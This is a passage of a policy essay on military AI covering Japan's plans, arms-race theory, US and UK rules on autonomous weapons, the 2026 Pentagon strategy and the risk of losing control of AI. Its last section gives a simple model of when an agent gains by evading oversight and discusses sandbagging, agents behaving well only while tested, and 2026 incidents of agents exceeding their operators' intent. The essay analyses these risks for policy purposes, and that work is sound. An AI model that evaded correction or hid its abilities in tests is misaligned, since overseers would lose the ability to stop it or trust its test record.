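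Japan's recent plans point towards a much larger role for AI. The Ministry of Defense's June briefing, *Transformation of Defense Capabilities* (2026), sets the goal of making decisions faster and more accurately than an adversary. Japan's forces would use AI to process data quickly, and would disrupt the adversary's command networks to slow its decisions. The briefing says that China uses its drones mainly for reconnaissance and early warning, but may later send swarms of cheap ones to overwhelm defences. At the end of August, the ministry's *Overview of the Fiscal 2027 Budget Request* (2026) listed AI first among nine priorities. Sina Military's *Japan Plans to Revise Three Security Documents, Stressing Use of AI* (2026), citing the Japanese news agency Kyodo, reported that a draft of the procurement programme included more than 50,000 uncrewed systems.

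Rivalry with China is only part of the reason. The June briefing also cites a shrinking population, which will leave the forces with fewer recruits. *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that the ministry studied the war between Iran and the US-Israeli side and concluded that Japan's forces must not fall behind the speed of American decision-making. So Japanese planners are trying to keep up with an ally as well as a rival, since two forces that decide at very different speeds will struggle to fight together.

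In November officials showed the governing party an outline that lists innovation in AI and other technology among six changes in Japan's security environment, as Phoenix Television's *Japan Plans to Revise Its National Security Strategy* (2026) also reported. Shimbun Akahata's *Outline of the Three Security Documents* (2026) added that the government would strongly promote "intelligentised warfare". If so, Tokyo has adopted the Chinese military's term for its own plans. But Akahata is the newspaper of the Japanese Communist Party, which opposes the revision, and the phrase may have described what China is doing. The published text should make clear whether the term refers to Japan's plans or China's.

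The ministry's new AI guidelines, the *Defense AI Vision*, read less like preparation for a race. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Defence Ministry's New Guidelines on Using AI* (2026), the first principle leaves judgement and responsibility with people, and officials intend to measure success by changes in the forces' work rather than by the number of AI systems they install.

### Whether talk of a race starts one

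Critics argue that governments which describe AI as a race help to create one. Political scientists call the underlying problem the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look threatening to another, which responds in kind. Japan's 2022 defence strategy describes a threat as a combination of capability and intention. Outsiders can't reliably see intention, so Japan prepares against what its neighbours are able to do. If Chinese planners reason the same way, each side will see the other's precautions as evidence of a threat.

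Race language could make this worse by leading a government to overestimate its rival and spend too much, and by persuading officials to be less cautious. In 2018 the researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race could encourage people to cut corners on safety even if no race was under way. President Trump's 2025 order on AI made "global AI dominance" a stated aim, and Mishra and colleagues note that he revoked his predecessor's ethical guidance in the same period. This fits the warning but is weak evidence for it, because his administration disliked regulation for other reasons as well.

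The usual reply is that rivals will invest in AI however planning documents describe it, because it is useful to any army and companies are developing it anyway. On this view, a government that softened its language would only be surprised later. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence took this position in 2021 when it dismissed the value of a Chinese or Russian promise on autonomous weapons.

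A model by the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson, who studied arms races between the world wars, helps to separate the two claims. Let *x* and *y* be two states' spending on military AI:

d*x*/d*t* = *ay* − *mx* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *bx* − *ny* + *h*

Here *a* and *b* measure how strongly each state reacts to the other, *m* and *n* measure how much cost restrains each state's spending, and *g* and *h* represent the reasons each would spend even without a rival. The critics believe that *a* and *b* are large and that race language raises them, while their opponents believe that *g* and *h* explain most of the spending.

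If the two states are alike and *a* is smaller than *m*, spending settles at *g*/(*m* − *a*). With *m* at 0.5, that is 2*g* if neither state reacts to the other's spending (*a* = 0). If *a* is 0.4, it is 10*g*, and four-fifths of that is a response to the other side's spending. If *a* exceeds *m*, there is no stable level and spending keeps climbing.

Both camps can find examples in the history of weapons. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1961 satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, yet by 1967 the United States had deployed a thousand Minuteman missiles. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme, but Moscow signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme. The historian Raymond Garthoff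 argued, however, that American disinformation had helped to convince Soviet leaders that the United States was still making biological weapons.

### What would tell the two accounts apart

Rising budgets on both sides are weak evidence for either account, because both predict them. Mishra and colleagues cite an estimate that worldwide military spending on AI doubled between 2022 and 2023, from $4.6 billion to $9.2 billion. The 2023 figure was only about 0.4 per cent of the $2.4 trillion that governments spent on their forces that year.

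China's AI plan of July 2017 came three months after Project Maven began, too soon for Maven to have caused it. Chinese officers had studied the American Third Offset strategy since 2014, which suggests some reaction to American policy. They also took great interest in the March 2016 victory of AlphaGo, a program made by Google DeepMind, over the Go champion Lee Sedol. That match would have impressed them whatever the Pentagon had written. The early record therefore supports the view that China's interest in AI was partly a reaction to the United States and partly independent.

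If countries without a main rival invest in military AI about as eagerly as the United States and China, rivalry can't be the chief cause. *The Very Long Game* found AI high on the agenda in all twenty-five countries it covers, though only some of them start from a particular threat. This supports the reply to the critics, but the editors chose countries that were already interesting for defence AI. Many of those countries also copy what the Pentagon does, so American race language may reach them indirectly.

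A change of wording with no change of plans would also help show whether language drives Beijing's reaction, and Japan has come close to trying one. Some defence officials preferred to speak of a "new way of defending", because a "new way of fighting" sounded aggressive and they needed taxpayers to accept the cost, according to Sputnik's *Japanese Government Proposes the Concept of a "New Way of Defending"* (2026), which relayed Kyodo's reporting. A former defence minister complained about word games. The defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, used the softer phrase in parliament on 4 June. Fifteen days later the Chinese military's website published *The expansionist essence of Japan's revision of the 'Three Security Documents'* (2026). The softer phrase evidently did not soften that article's view of the revision, which counts a little against the idea that language drives the reaction. But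 missiles, nuclear policy and the defence budget offend Beijing more than AI does. China Central Television's December report dwelt on all three and never mentioned AI.

The most useful test would be for one state to visibly hold back a military AI programme it wanted for several years, to see whether its rival slowed down. No major power has tried this. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, much as the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had recommended in 2021, but neither country had to give up anything it was known to want.

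Even if one side did hold back, the other would find it hard to confirm. Belief in the missile gap ended when analysts counted launch sites in satellite photographs. Satellites can photograph a data centre too, but the pictures won't show whether the computers inside are training a targeting system or a shopping assistant.

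## The view of AI as a delegate acting under a commander

A government that trains a targeting system has to decide which choices to hand over to it. Officials who write about that decision usually treat AI as a delegate whose authority a commander can limit or take back.

The practical case for delegating is strong. An anti-ship missile can arrive a minute or two after it crosses the horizon, too soon for a crew to debate each shot, and a drone can't ask for instructions once an enemy has jammed its radio. Armed forces also have long experience of delegating decisions. A general who can't see the whole front tells each colonel what to achieve and lets them choose the method. Planners must work out how far they can safely extend this practice to software. The Pentagon has had written rules on delegating to weapons since 2012.

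### Who picks the target

Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. That version and the 2023 revision both classify weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, while a semi-autonomous one engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A drone ordered to destroy the tank column on a certain road is semi-autonomous, because a particular formation counts as a specific group. A drone ordered to destroy any tank of a certain model that it finds in a valley is autonomous, because a model of tank does not count as a specific group.

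Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find possible targets, rank them, time the shot and steer the missile, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack. An officer who approves a machine's suggestions all day is still formally the person who selects the targets, so a system that only proposes targets remains under the lighter rules for semi-autonomous weapons, however quickly the officer works.

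The standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" applies to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. In a 2018 paper for talks at the United Nations, American officials explained that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. For example, if a commander sends a drone to hunt for enemy radars over a stretch of sea for two hours, the commander has judged the area, the time, the kind of target and the chance that civilian ships are nearby, and the drone picks the particular radar.

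Human Rights Watch objects that "appropriate" is vague and that the directive is weak on accountability. The word is vague, since an officer could not tell from it whether two hours is acceptable and twenty is not. But a precise rule would have to fit both a ship's last-second defences and a drone that searches for days. The Pentagon instead relies on senior officials to judge each new weapon.

### What the reviewers check

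Before formal development, those officials verify that an autonomous weapon's design will keep each attack within the time and area the commander intended and, if it can't, will break off the attack or ask an operator. They also consider the risk to people and things that aren't targets, the protection against tampering, the plans for testing the weapon against an enemy trying to defeat it, and a preliminary legal opinion. Before fielding, they require test results showing, for example, that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

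A careful officer treats a new lieutenant in much the same way, assigning a bounded task, telling the lieutenant to ask when in doubt, and correcting mistakes.

The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the review. It also exempts systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, provided an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects. Systems that use jamming or other non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are exempt too. The review therefore applies mainly to weapons that search for targets or may choose people as targets. Even for these, any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The directive does not define urgent need or set a time limit on waivers, though Congress has since asked for reports on them.

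### Small changes in 2023

The revised policy is 24 pages long, up from 15, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023), but Human Rights Watch found that it did not radically change the original. Scharre (2023), who led the working group behind the original, published a commentary on the new text. A few differences between the two versions matter for the idea of AI as a delegate.

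In 2012 the Department of Defense wrote that testing would "ensure" that weapons functioned as anticipated. In 2023 officials wrote that it would provide "sufficient confidence". They added that minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels, not pursuing the lowest possible risk by never firing. The newer wording is more accurate, since testing cannot guarantee how a weapon will function, but it leaves officials to decide what is acceptable.

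The 2012 waiver clause let the deputy secretary waive every part of the review except the legal opinion. The 2023 clause drops that exception, although a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to legally review the weapons they buy or modify. Officials also removed a sentence that barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets after losing their radio link. The deletion probably matters less than it seems, because both versions require senior approval for a drone that can do this.

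The phrase "loss of control" does not appear in the 2023 version. Officials had used it repeatedly in 2012, several times followed by "to unauthorized parties", so their main fear was that an enemy would hijack the weapon. In 2023 they wrote instead of unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system". Neither version contains much about a weapon that resists its own operators, though both require testers to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior".

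### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

The White House's ninety-day deadline for a new version of the directive passed on 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. Officials published the 2012 and 2023 versions, so withholding a new one would break with past practice.

In the memorandum ordering the rewrite, the White House asked for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". This wording treats AI as a delegate, since such a requirement would make no sense for a rifle. But the same memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, so an AI system must respect the chain without being part of it.

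A Pentagon official similarly said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of AI. The official also claimed that, under the directive, a human operator has always been "in the loop". That phrase does not appear in the directive's 2023 text, which sets out how officials may approve weapons that select and attack targets without further human action.

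Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth in June to ask how the revised autonomous weapons policy would prevent friendly fire. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident, so that a host country would close its bases or airspace to American forces. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported his complaint that ninety days was too short.

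Other critics think the directive covers too little. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that officials still look for autonomy in the drone or missile, even though the decision to strike is moving into software that directs many drones at once. Their evidence comes mostly from Ukraine, which fields around 400 types of drone. One strike there with a small piloted drone can take three to six people, including a pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer and a commander. Bondar and Mande see software as the only way to cut that number. They want the directive to cover any agent that can select and engage targets without a person, whether it runs in a munition or a headquarters.

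Extending the rules on autonomous weapons to headquarters software would close a gap, but the reviews would be hard to keep up with. The current rules call for a new senior review when a weapon's algorithms change substantially from the approved version. Headquarters software may change every few weeks, too often for three senior officials to review. Noah Tan, writing for Just Security, favours a smaller update to the definitions and thinks people too often treat autonomous weapons and agentic warfare as one thing.

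According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, a House draft of the next defence act would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI that recommends or "materially" influences decisions about force. The guidelines would cover software that proposes targets but leaves the choice to an officer. Such software is not currently subject to senior review.

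### The British definition

A British defence ministry doctrine note on unmanned aircraft, published in March 2011, defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". Such a system would use that understanding and its perception of its surroundings to choose between courses of action without depending on human oversight. It would, in effect, be self-aware. The note classed everything simpler as automated, meaning that it follows rules set in advance.

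Unlike the American definition, which depends on what a machine does, the British one depends on what it understands. No machine in 2011 could meet the British definition, not even the ships' guns that had been able to fire at incoming missiles by themselves since around 1980. British ministers could therefore promise never to develop fully autonomous weapons and still keep everything Britain owned or planned to buy.

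The British definition still makes some sense. A landmine selects and attacks its victim without further action by an operator, but nobody would call it a subordinate. The Pentagon has to exclude mines from its directive by name, while the British definition excludes them automatically because it requires understanding, which a mine lacks. If "delegate" means something like a junior officer, the British definition is closer to the ordinary meaning of the word.

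A fuller doctrine publication replaced the note in 2017 and kept the definition. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI complained that it differed from the definitions other governments used and asked the ministry to change it by the end of that year, but ministers refused. In practice the ministry changed its position in June 2022, when its policy on responsible AI ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets "without context-appropriate human involvement". This test concerns the people around the machine and resembles the American standard, including its use of the flexible word "appropriate". A second Lords committee asked for a working definition of autonomous weapons in December 2023, and the government declined again, partly because it thought any definition would soon be out of date.

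AI agents have made the 2011 wording more interesting than it was when ministers were defending it. An agent can read an order in plain English, break it into tasks and choose between plans. People disagree about whether that is understanding, and few would call it self-awareness, but in 2011 there was no machine to argue about. The same examples come out differently under the two definitions:

| Example | US category (2023) | Senior review? | Autonomous under the UK's 2011 definition? |
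|---|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a tank its gunner chose | Semi-autonomous | No | No |
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles while a sailor watches | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No, exempt as a defence | No |
| Drone that hunts for any enemy radar in an area | Autonomous | Yes | No |
| Software that proposes targets to an officer | Semi-autonomous at most | No | No |
| Agent that chooses targets and assigns weapons to them | Disputed | Disputed | Arguable |

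### Agents in the January 2026 strategy

The fifth kind of system in the table is one that the Pentagon now wants. The Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy on 9 January as a six-page memo from Hegseth, who wants an "AI-first" force. It starts seven projects, each with a single leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration within six months:

- *Swarm Forge* pairs elite combat units with technology developers to find new ways of fighting with and against AI.
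- *Agent Network* develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".
- *Ender's Foundry* improves combat simulations.
- *Open Arsenal* aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours rather than years.
- *Project Grant* is about deterrence, and seeks to replace "static postures" with "dynamic pressure".
- *GenAI.mil* gives commercial AI models to the department's three million staff.
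- *Enterprise Agents* works out how to build and deploy agents for office work.

The public memo treats AI as equipment in most of its seven projects. Agent Network comes closest to treating it as a delegate, because an agent that executes the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, does more than advise. The memo does not mention Directive 3000.09 or human judgement. A classified annex covers other projects and may include more on these points.

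Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in use within thirty days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. The rule makes sense for office work, where staff with an old model are worse off, but it fits badly with delegation. Officers come to trust subordinates by watching them work, and under this rule the subordinate may be replaced as soon as a vendor releases something better. Each new model has its own weaknesses, so tests of the old model count for less. If a new model substantially altered an autonomous weapon's algorithms, the directive would call for a new senior review, which would be hard to finish in thirty days.

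The memo does not settle whether it or Directive 3000.09 would take precedence. It lists test and evaluation among the areas where staff must remove "blockers", and creates a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute, such as those in the directive. The directive allows only the deputy secretary to waive its senior review, and the board can refer disputes to the deputy secretary. But the memo also orders officials to bring existing AI policy into line with it.

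The most quoted sentence of the memo after "speed wins" is Hegseth's claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Hegseth does not define the word and offers no evidence for the comparison, which can hardly be true of every system. Suppose testers need *t* months, each month of delay costs *D*, and testing lowers the chance of a serious failure from *p* to *q*. If a failure would cost *L*, testing is worth the wait when

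(*p* − *q*)*L* > *Dt*

If three months of testing cut the chance of a serious failure from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the wait is worthwhile when a failure would do more harm than 75 months of delay. An agent that processes travel claims could hardly do that much damage, so Hegseth is probably right about most of Enterprise Agents. An agent that assigns weapons to targets could fire on allied troops. During a war, a month's delay might also be terrible, so testing such an agent first could be right or wrong. In peacetime the case for testing it first is much stronger, unless one accepts Hegseth's premise that the race is already on.

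The memo also requires officials to put "any lawful use" language into all AI contracts within 180 days, so that suppliers can't forbid uses the law allows. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Anthropic then rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what the magazine calls unprecedented coercive action against the company.

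### The Air Force and the new command

The Department of the Air Force (2026) published its own AI strategy in April, for both the Air Force and the Space Force. The strategy describes threats that are "too fast, too numerous, and too complex for human operators to ...", which is a standard argument for delegating. But its remedy is human-machine teaming that "augments" decisions, and most of the applications are familiar ones such as maintenance and logistics. Delegation appears in the training plan, which includes courses in "agentic AI management" that will apparently teach staff to supervise agents as well as use them.

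The strategy weakens the supervision that delegation relies on. A board that used to manage the risks of AI will now concentrate on "aggressive barrier removal". Testers are to collect enough evidence for a quick decision to field a system, and to avoid "an exhaustive checklist". They must still assess safety and match their scrutiny to the risk of the mission. A careful commander could therefore run a rigorous programme under this strategy, but an impatient one could easily use it to justify rushing.

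On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes as the military's twelfth combatant command. In April he had told Congress to expect a less senior "sub-unified" command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a four-star officer will lead the new command and that the target date is 1 October 2027. Owen West, a former Goldman Sachs trader, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, lead a team called Project Agincourt that is preparing for the command.

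By the test of actor, danger and remedy, the approved mission of the Autonomous Warfare Command treats AI as equipment, although the command's name suggests that machines will fight on their own authority. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the mission from a memo of 30 November, in which West and Strasiser write of building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", meaning that cheap drones should destroy expensive targets. Even the "autonomous warfighters" whom Hegseth promised at Quantico are people, for whom the services are creating new career paths. The command also needs a law from Congress. The memo sets 7 January 2027 as the deadline for nominating its first commander. Without legislation, according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate whatever authority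 is available.

### Commanding agents as subordinates

A few officers want to take the idea of delegation literally. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, argues that armed forces win by commanding, and that "use" is a verb for tools. Since 2023 Nichols has tested this at home with dozens of AI agents, which run on a few computers in a Maryland basement and search day and night for underpriced AI hardware before resellers buy it. The agents work under mission command, the military practice in which a commander explains the purpose of an operation and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it, even when they can't reach the commander.

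Nichols proposes that the Pentagon put AI agents in units under human commanders and qualify them task by task, as it does with soldiers. An agent's general reputation isn't enough to judge it by. In tests by METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI models can complete, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a thirty-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had managed. A commander who knew an agent's record on each task could assign work accordingly. Trust would come from watching how the agents performed when cut off from their commander.

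This is the best version of the delegate view for general-purpose agents, because it replaces the vague question of whether AI is ready with many small questions that tests can answer. But the same results also weaken it. A soldier who can do thirty hours of robotics can almost certainly do a ten-second job, so a commander can infer a great deal about a person from a few qualifications, but much less about an agent. Six successes out of six are also weak evidence, since an agent that succeeds only 61 per cent of the time would pass all six about one time in twenty. The basement agents compete with resellers, who have no reason to jam or deceive them, so their experience doesn't show how agents would behave against an army that was trying to confuse them.

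Some proposals go further than delegation and would put a machine inside the chain of command, which the White House now defines as made up of individuals. Nichols mentions a proposal from 2000 for a "machine commander", and a British officer who suggested promoting a robot to corporal, with humans under its command.

### A machine that cannot answer for an order

Nichols concedes the main objection, which is that a person given a position by an officer becomes answerable for what happens in it, but an AI agent does not. A court can't imprison it, and demotion means nothing to it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could therefore be blamed for some of the deaths caused by fully autonomous weapons. In such cases, he argued, the programmers did not intend the death, the commander gave a lawful order and could not have foreseen the result, and the machine cannot be guilty.

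Nichols argues that the commander must own every risk, and the directive similarly places duties of care on whoever authorises, directs or operates a weapon. Armed forces already hold commanders responsible in this way, and a ship's captain may lose command over a collision that happened while the captain was asleep. But losing a command is less serious than being convicted of a war crime. Under international law, a court can convict commanders for crimes their subordinates committed if the commanders knew or should have known and failed to act. That rule applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and a machine can't commit one. After an unforeseen killing by an AI agent, the commander would therefore probably face a ruined career but not a conviction.

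Ordinary weapons also cause some deaths for which no one can justly be held responsible, for example when a bomb's guidance fails and it hits a house. Sparrow's problem therefore predates AI, but it grows with each decision that commanders hand over, and grows faster if they have little time to get to know the agents they must answer for.

Soldiers have a duty to refuse a plainly unlawful order, and that duty has sometimes stopped a massacre. Replacing them with an agent that carries out every order removes this check. Companies such as Anthropic have tried to supply part of it by restricting what their models may do. The Air Force strategy rejects this on the ground that American law, and not "arbitrary private-sector policy", should govern how the service uses AI. An officer can also fairly object that a model that refuses a lawful order in battle could get people killed. A model that can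 refuse orders may also one day act against its operators' intent, though one that never refuses gives no protection against an unlawful order.

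## The view of AI as a system that may escape control

An AI agent can act against its operators' intent without refusing an order. Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a statement to Parliament by the British minister for AI, describes several such cases from the summer of 2026, reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute. In each case, people gave an agent a task, usually with some rules, and left it to work for hours or days with little or no further instruction. The agents chose their own methods, and some did things that nobody had intended.

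These agents worked with digital tools. The fourth description of AI concerns what would happen if a similar agent served an armed force and its operators could not stop it. Few defence ministries have publicly described AI this way, and civil officials wrote most of the texts that do so clearly.

### The strongest case

The argument starts with the difficulty of saying exactly what one wants. Suppose a headquarters tells an agent to keep an air defence network running as much as possible. Maintenance takes radars offline, so the agent might keep postponing it until a radar breaks. AI researchers call this goal misspecification. The agent pursues the objective people gave it, which differs from the one they intended.

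The same agent has a reason to avoid interruption, because a technician who switches it off also stops it from keeping the network running. Suppose it cares only about finishing its task and will finish with probability *p* if nobody interferes. Its operators would normally interrupt it with probability *r*. If it evades their oversight, they will notice and stop it with probability *d*. The agent does better by evading when

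*p*(1 − *d*) > *p*(1 − *r*)

which reduces to *d* < *r*. If officers would stop the agent three times in ten but would catch only one evasion in ten, evading raises its chance of finishing from 0.7*p* to 0.9*p*. Closer supervision raises *r*, so it makes evasion more attractive unless it also makes evasion easier to catch.

Developers train real agents to accept correction as well as to finish tasks. In this model, that training penalises evading correction, so the argument depends on the training being unreliable. The AI Security Institute (2026), which wrote to the British prime minister on 29 November, holds that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The *International AI Safety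 Report 2026*, which the British government commissioned, recommends layering several methods, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

Testing is less useful for a system that may escape control than for a faulty classifier, because even a long run of error-free trials is good evidence only if the system behaves in trials as it will in service. The House of Lords Library describes "sandbagging", in which a system underperforms on a test to hide what it can do. An agent that can recognise a test could also behave well until the test is over, in which case a perfect record would prove very little.

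Such an agent would have more means to do harm in the armed forces, which connect AI to weapons, sensors and secret networks. Armed forces also have a good reason to make machines hard to stop. An enemy who can forge a recall order can send a drone home, so engineers design drones to reject orders that seem false. If a drone wrongly rejects a genuine order, its own side can't recall it. The Library lists protection from interference among the reasons people might deliberately build an AI system that is difficult to control.

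Operators can also lose control of a system that does nothing to evade them, which the Library calls the passive route. The system's decisions may be too fast or too opaque for anyone to follow, staff may trust it too much, or competition may push an organisation to automate more than it can oversee. A reviewer who approves hundreds of targets a day has already lost some control in this way, even if the system has not yet gone against anyone's intent.

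In January 2026 the Library reported that experts agreed AI systems could not undermine human control at the time, but disagreed about when, if ever, the risk would become significant. Evidence that AI is becoming more capable has grown quickly since then. In 2023 the UK government's science office thought AI needed better planning, memory and self-correction before agents could do more than basic tasks without human oversight. By September 2026 Narayan was reporting that leading models could complete long, complex tasks with little or no help once somebody had set them. The AI Security Institute found that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most of the newest models were well ahead of that trend.

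In the summer's incidents, agents went beyond what their operators intended, which is good evidence for half of the definition of loss of control. The incidents are weaker evidence for the other half, that operators can't correct such agents, because the operators found out and reported what had happened. The agents were also working on tasks that people had set, so they seem more overzealous than rebellious. That is only a little reassuring, since an overzealous agent with access to missiles could do as much damage as a rebellious one.

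### The American wording from 2023 to 2025

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (October 2023) defined a class of large, general-purpose AI models that could pose a serious risk to security. Its examples of that risk were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception.

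The clause on evasion could cover either a model that deceives its own operators or a person who uses a model to hide from the authorities. But the order also required developers to tell the government how such models performed in safety tests, including tests of whether they might replicate themselves, which suggests that officials were worried about the model itself. Paul Scharre, in notes on the order for the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), called all three risks "somewhat speculative", though early signs of the abilities had already appeared. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

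To address the worry that AI may escape control, President Biden told the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, to test at least two leading models within 180 days if their developers cooperated. He gave the order in the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. The testers would check, among other things, whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and whether it could automate the development of other dangerous models. Biden also defined AI safety to cover "unintended behavior".

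The institute's civilian testers looked for dangerous autonomy in commercial models, but they were not responsible for evaluating AI that the government might use for national security. Biden left this evaluation to the agencies that wanted to use the AI, including the Pentagon, and gave them a list of nine kinds of risk, such as bias, data leaks, poor performance and sabotage by foreign states. None of the nine covers a system that works well but acts against its operators.

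Researchers outside government were more direct. In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd published *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* for RAND, a research organisation that has advised the US armed forces since the 1940s. The five problems were that AGI might give one country a decisive weapon, gradually shift the balance of power, help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, act as an agent in its own right, or make the world unstable while states raced to build it. The fourth problem included the possibility that a system would resist being switched off. Mitre and Predd also warned that solving one problem could worsen another. For instance, a government that hurries to get the decisive weapon first has less time to find out whether it can switch the weapon off.

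Five months later Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced a bill for a Pentagon committee on AGI, US Congress' *S. 2604* (2025). In December Congress enacted a revised version as US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), which created the AI Futures Steering Committee. Several of the changes bear on control:

| | Senate bill, July 2025 | Law, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
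| Committee's name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Meaning of AGI | Systems that could match or exceed human intelligence in most cognitive tasks | Not defined |
| Limits on AI | Ethical and policy guardrails | Ethical, policy and technical guardrails to keep "appropriate human decision making" and prevent misuse |
| Human override | Not mentioned | The committee must assess it |
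| Paying for AI | Purchase commitments, loans, loan guarantees | A broad estimate of money, staff and infrastructure |

Rounds's bill treated AGI as something the Pentagon should adopt and rivals might get first. The law keeps both ideas and adds that the committee must assess "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence". This is the closest Congress has come to writing the fourth description into defence law, but it falls short because the law requires the committee to study override without requiring anyone to provide it. Congress listed override among the effects of AI on commanders, and asked for the guardrails only "to the extent practical". The dangers the law names are misuse and adversaries' AI.

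An override is also useful against ordinary faults, so the clause belongs under both the description of AI as a delegate and the fourth description, of AI as a system that may escape control. The committee's report should show which one its members had in mind. Congress required the Pentagon to publish the unclassified part, and the whole section expires at the end of 2027.

### The memorandum of June 2026

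Trump replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026, withdrawing its order for civilian tests of autonomous behaviour. An executive order issued three days earlier had set up a different check. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, explains that the National Security Agency will decide which models are powerful enough to qualify, and that developers may then submit them for government review before release. The Congressional Research Service describes the order as treating advanced AI systems as "potential dual-use tools". The order mainly addresses what hackers might do with them.

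The White House's June memorandum requires all AI for national security to be designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Its public summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), repeats the last three terms. Steerability means being able to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues the objectives people give it, which is close to what AI researchers mean by alignment. This requirement is in some tension with Hegseth's judgement in January that moving too slowly was the greater risk.

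Officials must assure that systems are designed to be controllable, which is a weaker requirement than showing that control works. The memorandum orders rigorous testing to assure confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability. That list omits steerability and controllability, which appear again as subjects for research if Congress provides the money. Testers may still check for both, since the White House also ordered standard test methods within 120 days and did not list what they should measure.

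The definition of controllability is also loose, because it requires only that operators be able to take corrective action "as needed". An operator who reads an agent's log each morning and fixes the previous day's mistakes arguably meets it. That is good enough for software that schedules maintenance, but if the agent assigns weapons to targets, a correction the next morning would come too late.

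The White House defined "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting and recovering from "performance degradation or data loss or spillage", including malfunctions and attacks. This does not fit an agent that gets round a restriction to finish its job, because the agent has not malfunctioned or been attacked and may be performing very well. A lawyer could argue that the definition covers sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, because it includes "intentional" degradation, but the drafters more probably had saboteurs in mind. The public text defines the term but never uses it, so the definition may matter mainly in the classified annex. The public text also does not mention AGI or loss of control.

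### Control over the machine, the supplier and the chain of command

The memorandum deals with control of three things. One is the machine, which its operators control if they can correct or stop it. When AI researchers worry about loss of control, they mean the loss of this ability.

To keep control over AI suppliers, a White House memorandum told agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" could disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, and any exception can last no more than a year. Most readers connected these rules with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, sums up the demand as no "kill switches" in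 *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Horowitz.

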